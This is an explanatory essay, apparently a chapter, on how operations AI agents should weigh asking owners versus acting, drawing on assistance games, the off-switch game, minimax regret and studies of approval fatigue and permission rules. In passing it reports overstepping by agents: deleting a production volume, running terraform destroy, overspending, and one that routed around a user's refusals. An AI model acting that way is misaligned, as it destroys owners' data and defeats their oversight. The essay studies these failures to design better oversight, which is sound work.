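The examples so far treat the owner as a source of facts. Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treat the user and the agent as two players on the same side. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot are both scored by what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the human's wishes, without a separate rule for asking questions, and gives the human a reason to reveal them.

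In one of their examples, the human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples, but the robot might conclude from this that they mostly want staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own work, but the robot can infer that they want both and make 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, an owner who takes ten seconds to add "but keep it cheap" to a request gives up a little time for a better result.

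A companion paper connects the theory to permission. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three choices. It can carry out an action, propose the action and let the human stop it, or switch itself off. If the human always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, proposing is never worse than the other two, and the advantage has a simple formula when the action can turn out in only two ways:

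value of proposing = the smaller of (chance the action is good × what it gains) and (chance it is bad × what it loses)

For the commitment, these two amounts are $10,500 and $12,000, so proposing it is worth the smaller, $10,500. In the checkout case, renting servers instead of waiting has a 60% chance of gaining $1,910 and a 40% chance of losing $40. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives $1,146 and $16, so proposing is worth $16. These values are the same as before because a veto answers the question "do you want this?"

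The result depends on the robot being uncertain, since a robot that already knows what the human wants learns nothing from a veto. The human must also be reasonably good at judging the action. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In operations, a developer who doesn't know the company's plans for next year may be the wrong person to approve a one-year commitment, even if they reply quickly.

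Assistance games are very hard to solve exactly, so practical agents use approximations. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work mostly covered small worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own method handles a building task with around 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that in repeated interaction, under a standard assumption about computing, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint strategy's long-run score.

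### Weakening the database: where averages mislead

Suppose the agent at 02:00 could instead speed up the checkout by switching off fsync, the PostgreSQL setting that flushes writes to disk, until the morning. This would save the $90 for servers, but if the operating system crashed before then, the company could permanently lose its order records, which we assume would cost it $500,000.

The agent might know that the server crashes about once every three years, or roughly one night in a thousand. It probably doesn't know what share of crashes would destroy the records. If nearly all of them would, the expected loss for the night is $500. If one in a hundred would, it is $5. Switching off fsync looks well worth it if the expected loss is $5 but a serious mistake if it is $500, and the agent has no evidence for choosing between the two estimates. Weighting them equally gives about $250, but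 nearly all of that comes from the higher estimate.

A better estimate of the probability would solve only part of the problem. An average is useful to a company that can take the same gamble thousands of times and absorb the losses. If the first loss would close the business, the savings from uneventful nights can't make up for it. The $500,000 figure is also doubtful because it estimates the cost of lost customers, legal claims and months of reconstruction that nobody has experienced yet.

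For a case like this, the agent can instead compare the worst regret each option could bring. Regret is the loss from the choice made, minus the loss from the best choice given what turns out to be true. If the agent rents servers and the night passes without a crash, its regret is the $90 it could have saved. If it switches off fsync and the records disappear, its regret is almost $500,000. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose worst regret is smallest, which here is renting the servers, and the agent can apply it without knowing any probabilities.

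Choosing the option with the smallest worst regret also agrees with the earlier results. Renting servers for the slow checkout has a worst regret of $40, against $1,910 for waiting. For the commitment, declining has a worst regret of $15,000, against $40,000 for signing. Tang and colleagues use the same measure to calculate how much a missing fact matters, by finding the plan with the smallest worst regret when the fact could be true or false. If that regret is zero, the plan is best either way and the agent has no reason to ask.

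Minimax regret suits choices where the harm would be permanent, its probability is little more than a guess, and a safer option has only modest drawbacks. It would work poorly as a general rule, because any restart has some tiny chance of corrupting a disk, and an agent that looked only at the worst case would never restart anything.

Asking would serve a different purpose here than in the commitment case. The owner probably doesn't know the chance of corruption either, but they can say whether they are willing to take the risk. Because servers are available for $90, the agent doesn't need to ask at 02:00. If there were no other remedy, it should ask and leave fsync on until the owner replied. A later section covers what to do if no reply comes.

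### REVOIR: estimating the value of a question

Unlike the examples above, which have two possible users and one possible question, a real request has many possible meanings, and the agent has to come up with the questions itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called REVOIR. It uses a language model for each part of the calculation and treats the conversation as an assistance game.

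1. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean. In the question-answering test there were five. A language model scores how well each one fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR turns the scores into probabilities.
2. It drafts several possible questions. For each question, it simulates the answer of a user with each of the possible intentions.
3. After each simulated answer, it revises the probabilities, prepares the response it would then give, and estimates how well that response would satisfy the user. The average of these estimates, minus the cost of reading the question and writing a reply, is the value of asking.
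4. It estimates the value of acting now in the same way. If the user can correct it afterwards, it adds the expected benefit of a correction, minus the effort of making one.
5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and acts otherwise. After a real reply, it starts again from the first step.

For the slow checkout, the list might include an owner who wants speed almost regardless of the bill, one who wants the smallest bill, and one who would accept a slow page but not a restart. Asking about the budget would separate the first two, and asking about downtime would identify the third.

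An agent may not need to ask first if the owner can easily correct its action afterwards. If the owner happens to wake at 04:00, sees the agent's message and stops the servers, they save $54 of the $90. The chance of such a correction strengthens the case for acting first, but not for deleting a volume, which the owner can't undo.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this effect on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With a small model and a generous word limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. With the smallest word limit, questions also fell, from 1.9 to 1.0, but questions and corrections together came to more than 1.9.

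REVOIR would need to estimate how likely a correction is differently for operations work. It uses the same figure for every action, based only on how unsure the agent is about the user's intention. Starting a server and deleting a volume would get the same figure, even though an owner can reverse only the first.

### What REVOIR achieved

The other test used simulated cooking tasks, in which a user might ask for an omelet without mentioning that they want non-dairy milk or like their drink served first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured the share of these hidden preferences that the agent satisfied, both for user profiles like those in the examples or training data and for new ones.

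| Method | Familiar profiles | New profiles | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, but even without them it nearly matched an agent that asked 22 questions.

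The value-of-information calculation explains only part of REVOIR's performance. One version of REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference, and another compared complete sets of preferences. Without examples, the second version satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, about the same as an ordinary prompted agent. Good questions evidently require a good description of what the agent is unsure about. An operations agent would probably do better to estimate separately how much its owner cares about speed, cost and data risk than to classify the owner as "speed-first" or "cost-first".

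Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with ordinary reasoning agents. One based on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve. They found similar trends in other small models. They think the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information. If so, paying for more reasoning won't necessarily make a company's agent ask better questions.

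Somewhat stronger models show a similar weakness on planning tasks. Tang and colleagues hid facts that would change the best plan, along with similar-sounding facts that wouldn't. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't. On the larger tasks, they no longer favored the useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these but learned only 37% of the facts it needed.

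None of these tests involved running a live system, and some of the differences matter. A chatbot can cover several meanings in one reply. When a user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions, and answering this way scored better than the methods that asked questions. An operations agent doesn't have that option when, for example, it must either sign a contract or decline it. REVOIR also asked all its questions before it started cooking, whereas many gaps in operations work appear only after a command has failed.

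REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss facts that matter in combination. In one of Tang and colleagues' ride-sharing tasks, learning that each journey has a 25-minute limit changes the best plan only if the agent already knows the other hidden facts. A method that values each question separately would therefore never ask about the limit first.

### Invented probabilities

The 60% in the checkout case is partly invented, and agents are bad at estimating such numbers, which limits how much the formula helps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict whether they would complete a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or declined contracts rationally, given their own estimates of success, but those estimates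 were too high, so their decisions were poor.

These studies measured agents' confidence in finishing a task, not their confidence about an owner's priorities, but there is little reason to expect agents to be much better at judging the latter. Still, many decisions don't need an accurate probability. The agent should rent servers for the checkout at any probability above 2%, and should ask about the commitment at any probability from 0.4% to 99.85%. Even an agent that inflated 70% to 95% would value an answer about the commitment at $2,000, and would ask. The costs are guesses too, and the agent can test them the same way, by checking whether doubling or halving them changes the decision.

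Some decisions depend on the exact number. For those, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using an agent's stated confidence to rank cases, but not as a probability until someone has corrected it against real results. Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that a small model learned to predict its failures earlier when it was rewarded for confidence that matched actual outcomes. The evidence comes mainly from text games, and an operations agent would have less feedback to learn from, because owners rarely tell it that a server was too expensive.

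### Losses that fall on other people

The checkout calculation counts only the owner's gains and losses. If the agent switches off fsync, the owner saves $90, but customers may lose their orders. The agent should include the customers' losses in the calculation, but doing so doesn't mean they have consented to the risk. Asking the owner doesn't fully protect customers either, because an owner who would bear little of the harm might agree.

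The original theory doesn't settle the matter either, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game with only one human. They mention a group of people with competing aims only as an interesting extension.

A partial solution is for the agent to check its authority before comparing expected results. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lets an agent stay silent, ask, offer a suggestion, or act. An agent that doesn't know whether it is authorized cannot act, however good the expected result, but it may still ask for permission. It then uses the value of information to help choose among the remaining options. For the order records, it would have to ask whoever is responsible for customer data.

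This rule protects third parties only as well as the company's own permissions do. If nobody in the company is responsible for defending customers' interests, the agent can raise the issue, but it can't determine a fair answer by calculation.

### Small choices that add up

An agent may be right to make one $90 decision without asking but wrong to make a hundred that way, as the accounting agent's $3 calls showed. Small risks also add up. If a thousand separate actions each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing data, the chance of at least one loss is about 9.5%.

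An agent should value the owner's answer by all the decisions it will inform, including later ones. If the checkout is likely to slow down on four similar nights, knowing the owner's priorities is worth about $64 instead of $16, which is more than the $60 cost of waking them. The agent would still do better to rent the servers on the first night and ask in the morning, when the question might cost $5 and the answer would cover all the later nights.

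The agent may not realise that it will face the same choice again, so it also needs a running total. *Proactive Service Agents* sets a separate budget for each type of harm that builds up, such as interruptions or losses of privacy. An operations agent could do the same for money and for risk to data. An owner might let it spend up to $300 a month on extra servers without asking. At $90 a night, it could rent them for three nights but would have to ask before the fourth.

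## What to ask, when, and how often

An agent that has used up its $300 and has to ask the user before the fourth night still has to choose its question well, because a cloud request can leave dozens of details open and the user won't care about most of them.

### Finding questions by comparing drafts

Yang and colleagues describe a systematic way to find questions to ask about vague cloud requests. Their agent plans infrastructure for Terraform, the tool Grigorev used, and asks one yes-or-no question at a time.

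1. It drafts ten different set-ups that could each satisfy the request.
2. It compares the resources they create, the connections between those resources, and the settings. Ordinary code does this comparison, without a language model.
3. For each difference, it calculates how evenly the drafts split.
4. It shortlists the most even splits, taking resources, connections and settings in turn so that no one type uses up all the questions. A language model then writes a plain question, such as whether the infrastructure should include a NAT gateway (which lets private servers reach the internet).
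5. It discards the drafts that contradict the answer and compares the rest. When fewer than two remain, it drafts new ones that fit all the answers so far.

The measure of evenness is entropy. If a share p of the drafts is on one side of a difference:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A five-to-five split of drafts scores 1, an eight-to-two split scores 0.72, and a nine-to-one split scores 0.47. The agent normally doesn't ask about splits that score 0.5 or less, because the answer would probably eliminate only one draft.

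The team tested the method on Ambig-IaC, a set of 300 tasks. A language model had rewritten precise requests as vague ones, and a simulated user answered questions by referring to the original configuration. The table shows how closely the resulting configuration's structure matched the original's, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

| Questions allowed | Comparing drafts | Model simply writes its own questions |
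|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 44.4% |
| 15 | 54.8% | 46.3% |

On a stricter measure, which required exactly the right resources and settings, the method scored 26.5% after 15 questions, compared with 19.5% for the best alternative. Terraform's own checks can't replace these questions, because at least 97% of each method's configurations passed the checks after one repair.

Going from five to 15 questions raised the structure score by only six points, and few owners would answer 15 questions about one request. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 64.7% with five questions, so using a stronger model helped more than asking more questions.

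### Ranking questions by what a mistake would cost

An even split may concern something trivial. Suppose an agent has ten drafts for a cheaper checkout system, and treats the share of drafts on each side as a rough probability of what the owner wants. It can then rank the differences by a simple version of the value of information:

priority = chance that the agent's preferred choice is wrong × cost of that mistake

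| Difference between the drafts | Split | Entropy | Preferred choice | Cost if wrong | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for 14 or 30 days | 5–5 | 1.00 | 14 days | $24 | $12 |
| Keep or drop a standby database | 9–1 | 0.47 | Keep | $4,800 | $480 |
| Delete or keep an old backup | 8–2 | 0.72 | Delete | $20,000 | $4,000 |

An agent that ranks its possible questions by entropy will ask about the logs first and won't ask about the standby database. If it ranks them by cost instead, it will ask about the backup first, and the logs won't be worth a message.

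The shares are poor estimates of probability, though, because ten drafts from one model reflect that model's habits more than the owner's wishes. If all ten used large machines, the agent would see no disagreement about size and wouldn't ask about it. The agent on DN42 might have drafted ten expensive clusters without considering the $5 server. An operations agent should therefore add one draft that is as cheap as possible and one that is as safe as possible, and price both.

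The simulated user also always had an answer because it could read the finished configuration, but a real owner may have no opinion on NAT gateways. The agent should explain the difference in terms of what the owner would notice, such as the monthly price and what would stop working.

### Asking after looking and before building

The same answer can be worth much less when it arrives late in a job. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026) tested agents on 84 task variants with missing information, drawn from three benchmarks. It covered four models on one benchmark and three of those four on the other two. The agents could not ask questions, so a simulated user volunteered the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected number of actions.

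The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing fact | Known from the start | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
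| Constraint, code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Clarifying the goal lost its value fastest, at least in the tool-use tasks. These took only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that started in the wrong direction had soon taken most of them. According to the paper, supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, remains worthwhile until about halfway through a task, but in tool use most of the benefit was gone by 30%.

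Late answers helped much more in code repair, presumably because an agent can rewrite code. Three of the rows above contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The third benchmark was too hard to reveal much about timing.

A budget counts as a constraint in this scheme, and an agent should ask about it before the first purchase. An agent that learns its budget after building a cluster can switch the machines off, but it can't recover the money. In the code-repair figures, about half the benefit remained at 90%, but those scores measure only whether the finished work was right and leave out what the agent spent on the way, so they don't justify asking about a budget late.

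Asking immediately is also a mistake, because an agent that hasn't looked at the system can't name the options or their prices, and HiL-Bench showed that many gaps become visible only during the work. The best time to ask about budget is usually after the agent has read the configuration and estimated the cost of two or three plans, but before it changes anything. If the plan later fails and the replacement is more expensive or riskier, the agent should ask again.

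Models did not time their own questions this well. In 300 further sessions where they could ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Long jobs may also need check-ins when the agent has no particular question. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing them, which weighs the time each check takes against the time it saves when it catches an error early. In a study, 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster with checks during the job than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred working that way. The model minimises only time, so an operations agent should also place a check before any step that spends a lot or destroys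 something, even if the last check was a minute ago.

### Why people approve without reading

If an agent asks for approval too often, its users may start approving requests without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic first reported. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

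In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own code to lose, so the 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own systems. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

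People seem to overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

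Anthropic responded with auto mode. A fast filter that leans towards blocking checks each of the riskier actions first, and the reviewing model reasons at length only about those the filter flags. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

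Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with the testers. An earlier version caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. These are all Anthropic's figures for its own product, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Auto mode does little to settle tradeoffs. The default rules Anthropic describes cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work, but not how much to pay for a faster service. An automatic reviewer can still help indirectly, because an owner who no longer approves 50 routine commands a day has more attention for a question about cost.

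### Choosing the moment

An interruption disrupts work for longer than the minute it takes to answer. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. Earlier studies summarised in *When2Talk* (2026) found that interruptions in the middle of an activity cause more errors and annoyance than those between activities.

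Field studies of AI assistants had similar results. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study with 229 interventions, developers were most receptive at natural breaks, such as when they had just finished a piece of code. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 53% of 398 interventions led to useful engagement, 12% disrupted the programmer and 35% got no response. Interventions between tasks generally worked best, but offering help after every completed block of code produced too many messages.

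An agent can apply this by holding a question about next month's capacity until the owner merges a change or finishes a meeting, but it should ask right away about a service that is failing now.

When the on-call engineer is asleep at 03:00, the agent has no natural break to wait for, so it must either wake them or leave the question until morning. It should wake them when the loss before morning would be large and it has no safe, cheap way to prevent that loss. A valuable answer is not enough reason on its own. The answer about the one-year commitment was valuable, but waiting for it cost little, so it didn't justify waking anyone.

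Someone woken by an agent's message is probably reading it on a phone and hasn't seen what the agent has been doing for the past hour, so the message has to make sense without logging in or reading the logs. It should also go to someone with the authority to decide. The on-call engineer may be allowed to approve a restart but not to accept a risk to customers' orders.

### From "Shall I proceed?" to a real choice

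"Shall I proceed?" is a poor question because the owner has to work out what the agent will do, what it will cost and what the alternatives are. Many will say yes without doing so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a fuller request helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's rule.

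The team divided 80 volunteers among four types of request, and each person judged six harmful and six harmless actions.

| What the request showed | Approved harmful actions | Approved harmless actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
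| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best version, almost a quarter of the harmful actions got through. That version also took twice as long to read as the bare description, so it would be impractical for an agent to write every request this way.

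Suppose the checkout page is slow because the database takes too long to write orders to disk. A good message to the person responsible for both the budget and the orders might read:

> Checkout is slow, with one request in 100 taking more than 900 ms. Option A is to move the database to faster disks, which costs $1.20 an hour more, or about $876 a month. I expect this to cut p99 to about 250 ms. It adds no risk to orders, and I can move the database back, but we can't recover the money spent. Option B is to turn off synchronous_commit, which costs nothing. I expect this to cut p99 to about 200 ms, but if the server crashes, the latest orders may be lost for good, even though customers have seen them confirmed. I recommend A because B would be at most 50 ms faster and puts orders at risk. Would you like A, B or neither? If I hear nothing by 14:30, I will start A and stop when it has cost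 $30, after about 25 hours. The $30 is within your $300 monthly limit.

With this question, the owner chooses between two outcomes, which is much easier than putting a price on a millisecond. The owner can probably say immediately whether $876 a month is too much. The question includes the monthly figure as well as the hourly one because $1.20 an hour sounds negligible.

The line about lost orders tells the owner what they could not get back. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. "Neither" is an option because a plain refusal can be ambiguous. One of their interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. If the owner rejects B, the agent should find out whether they object to that setting or to any risk to orders, since an objection to any risk rules out other shortcuts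 too.

A recommendation saves the owner effort but may also encourage them to agree without thinking, so the agent should give a reason they can check against the figures. Those figures are forecasts, and if the agent is guessing at the 250 ms without having measured it, it should say so. The last paragraph lets the owner safely ignore the message if the agent has chosen a sensible default, which the next section covers.

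### Bundling questions

If each question takes 15 minutes of the owner's concentration, four separate questions take up an hour. Putting them in one message might reduce that to 20 minutes. However, *Calm Agent* (2026) points out that grouping requests can delay an urgent decision. An agent can bundle questions that go to the same person and can wait equally long, and send urgent ones separately.

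Bundling also works badly when one answer affects the next question. Yang and colleagues' agent asks one question at a time because each answer may eliminate several drafts and their questions. If the owner is about to shut down the reporting system, the agent doesn't need to ask how fast its database should be. It should ask about the shutdown first and bundle only the questions it would need to ask either way.

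A bundle of requests shouldn't have a single "approve all" button if one of them is a deletion. An owner who has just agreed to four small server changes may well agree to the fifth item without reading it. The agent should get a separate answer about the deletion, and should probably ask for it in a separate message.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents that have a fixed budget of interruptions for each task. A budget forces an agent to save its questions for what matters. The paper also measures burden by more than the number of questions, since one long question can be more work than three short ones. For operations, the budget should cover only questions of convenience. An agent that has used up its budget on questions about server sizes must still be able to ask before it deletes a database.

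### Turning one answer into a standing rule

The best way to ask less often is to get more use out of each answer. If the owner agrees to faster disks today, the agent can ask whether it may do the same next time, and under what limits. It should not infer this permission from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

Rules people write for themselves are often far too broad. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. It counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as permissive in practice, such as one that allows every Python program.

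People can also make the opposite mistake and write rules that leave every decision open. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

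The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. It saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but saved little or no time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. It also blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group without rules. Most of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because someone approved them when asked, not because a rule allowed them.

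We can't tell from Yan's comparison why people with rules approved more. Perhaps requests felt safer to them once they had set up a policy. The categories were too coarse for rules to settle much in advance. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't, so "ask" was a reasonable choice for anyone who wanted only one of them.

A rule for an operations agent can be more exact. For the slow checkout page, it might read:

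> Until 31 January, the agent may add up to two servers to the checkout service when p99 latency has been above 300 ms for ten minutes. Each server may cost up to $1 an hour, and the total may not exceed $300 a month. This does not cover database settings or any other service. The budget owner agreed to this on 5 December.

The monthly limit is necessary because two servers running all the time would cost $1,460 a month without ever breaking the hourly limit. The p99 condition limits the spending to the problem the owner agreed to solve. The expiry date is needed because the owner's priorities can change. They may accept a higher bill during the Christmas sales but not in a quiet February.

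The agent should report each use of the rule in a daily or weekly summary that the owner can read when convenient. When the rule is about to expire, the agent can ask a better question than it could in December because it now has results: "I used this rule on six days. It cost $84 and kept p99 below 300 ms on five of them. Should I continue until April with the same limits?"

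## Choosing a default when nobody answers in time

An agent can ask a clear, well-timed question and still get no reply because the owner is asleep or on a plane, or has muted their phone. It then needs a default, the option it takes without an answer. The usual advice is to be conservative, but people mean different things by that.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

A finance department considers a choice conservative if it avoids unapproved spending, an on-call engineer if it keeps the service running, and whoever looks after the records if it puts no data at risk. Often one action meets all three standards, such as restarting a crashed web server. The standards conflict when a system is running out of a resource, because the agent then has to buy more, delete something to make room, or let the service stop.

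When a service is failing, doing nothing has consequences, just like any other option. If a database will stop at 03:00 unless the agent acts, leaving it alone means choosing an outage. That may be the right choice, but the agent should compare the consequences with those of the alternatives and explain its decision in the morning report.

### A disk with 40 minutes left

Suppose it is 02:20 and the disk under a shop's database has 10 GB free. It is filling at 15 GB an hour, so it will be full at 03:00. The owner has not answered the agent's message and will probably wake at 07:00. The agent has three options:

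- It can enlarge the disk by 500 GB, which costs $50 a month at $0.10 per GB. Many cloud services let customers enlarge a disk but not shrink it, so going back would mean copying the database to a smaller one.
- It can delete old logs. This is free, but the logs may be evidence, for instance in a dispute over fraudulent orders.
- It can leave the disk alone. The database then stops accepting writes and the shop can't take orders. At $300 an hour in lost sales, four hours cost $1,200.

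The agent doesn't have to choose at 02:20. If enlarging the disk takes up to ten minutes and the agent wants five in reserve, it can wait for a reply until 02:45, and it should put that deadline in its message. Meanwhile it can look for the cause. Someone may have left detailed debug logging on, and switching that off would cost nothing.

Suppose the agent finds no such cause. It estimates that losing logs the owner needs as evidence would cost $200,000, and that the chance of this is one in 10,000.

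| Option | Logs worthless | Logs are evidence | Expected cost | Worst case | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge by 500 GB (first month) | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Delete old logs | $0 | $200,000 | $20 | $200,000 | $199,950 |
| Leave the disk alone | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

Deletion has the lowest expected cost, while enlarging the disk has the smallest worst-case loss and the smallest maximum regret. But the case for deletion depends on a probability the agent made up. If the probability is one in 1,000, deletion has an expected cost of $200, and enlarging the disk is best on all three measures. Deletion has the lowest expected cost only if the probability is below one in 4,000, and nobody can tell whether it is by looking at a folder of old logs.

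Minimising the worst case and minimising the worst regret can also lead to different choices. At a smaller shop, a stopped database might cost $100 on a quiet night and $1,000 on a busy one. Adding 500 GB costs $600, because nobody there will move the database to a smaller disk for a year. Setting deletion aside, an agent that minimises the worst case enlarges the disk, because that costs $600 and letting the database stop could cost $1,000. But enlarging the disk on a quiet night costs $500 more than necessary, while letting the database stop on a busy night costs only $400 more. An agent that minimises the worst regret therefore lets the database stop.

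If deletion goes back on the list, the regret rule switches to buying the disk. Deleting worthless logs would have cost nothing, so the worst regret rises to $600 for buying and to $1,000 for stopping. This is a known flaw of minimax regret: adding an option that would never be chosen can change which of the others is chosen. An agent that uses the rule should remove unacceptable options before it calculates regret.

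Looking for a better option helps more than choosing between decision rules. Adding 100 GB would keep the database running until about 09:40 for $10 a month, or $120 a year. In the smaller shop, this option has a worst-case regret of $20, compared with $880 for letting the database stop. It also has a lower expected cost than letting the database stop, unless the agent is about 98% sure of a quiet night. The agent should still add enough space to leave a margin, because 10 GB would last only until 03:40 and some cloud services make customers wait hours before enlarging a disk again.

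### A default order

The 100 GB disk follows from an order of priorities that suits most operations work when nobody is available:

1. Rule out any action that could permanently lose or expose data, unless someone responsible for the data has allowed it.
2. Restore the service with the smallest reversible step, within a limit on money and time.
3. Report what happened and hand the decision back.

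Data comes first because the owner can reverse a decision to keep it. An owner who considers the logs worthless can delete them at 07:00, having paid $10 for extra space, but one who needed them could not recover them after deletion. Lost sales matter too, but the agent can estimate them from last week's orders, whereas its estimates are least reliable for rare and permanent losses.

An action counts as reversible if its effects can be undone in full, at a known cost and in a known time. Enlarging a disk qualifies even if the disk can't be shrunk, because the owner can copy the database to a smaller one, perhaps with an hour's work and a short interruption. The owner can't recover the rent already paid on the larger disk, but the agent knows how much it is, whereas it doesn't know how much losing a deleted log would cost.

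The report should include what the agent spent, which options it rejected, and when the disk will be full again. After that, the agent should leave the disk alone and not redesign the shop's storage. It also gains no new authority when nobody replies. If it asked to switch off fsync and got no answer, it should leave fsync on all night, however slow the checkout gets.

This order would have prevented most of the losses in the incidents described earlier. The ban on permanent data loss rules out `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club and the volume deletion at PocketOS. Deleting and recreating an environment, as Kiro reportedly did, is not the smallest step. A spending limit would have stopped the agent on DN42 and the accounting agent. But this is weak evidence for the order, because it is easy to write a rule that fits known cases. The PocketOS agent also assumed that the volume belonged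 to staging, so the ban would have helped only if the agent treated any volume it hadn't checked as irreplaceable.

A stronger objection is that a strict order gives data unlimited weight. An agent following it literally would keep a hospital's appointment system down all night to save last year's debug logs. The ban should therefore cover only data that somebody could plausibly need and nobody can regenerate. An agent is in no position to work out a different order at 02:20, so where people's health depends on a service, its owner should set one in advance.

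### Where the order gives the wrong answer

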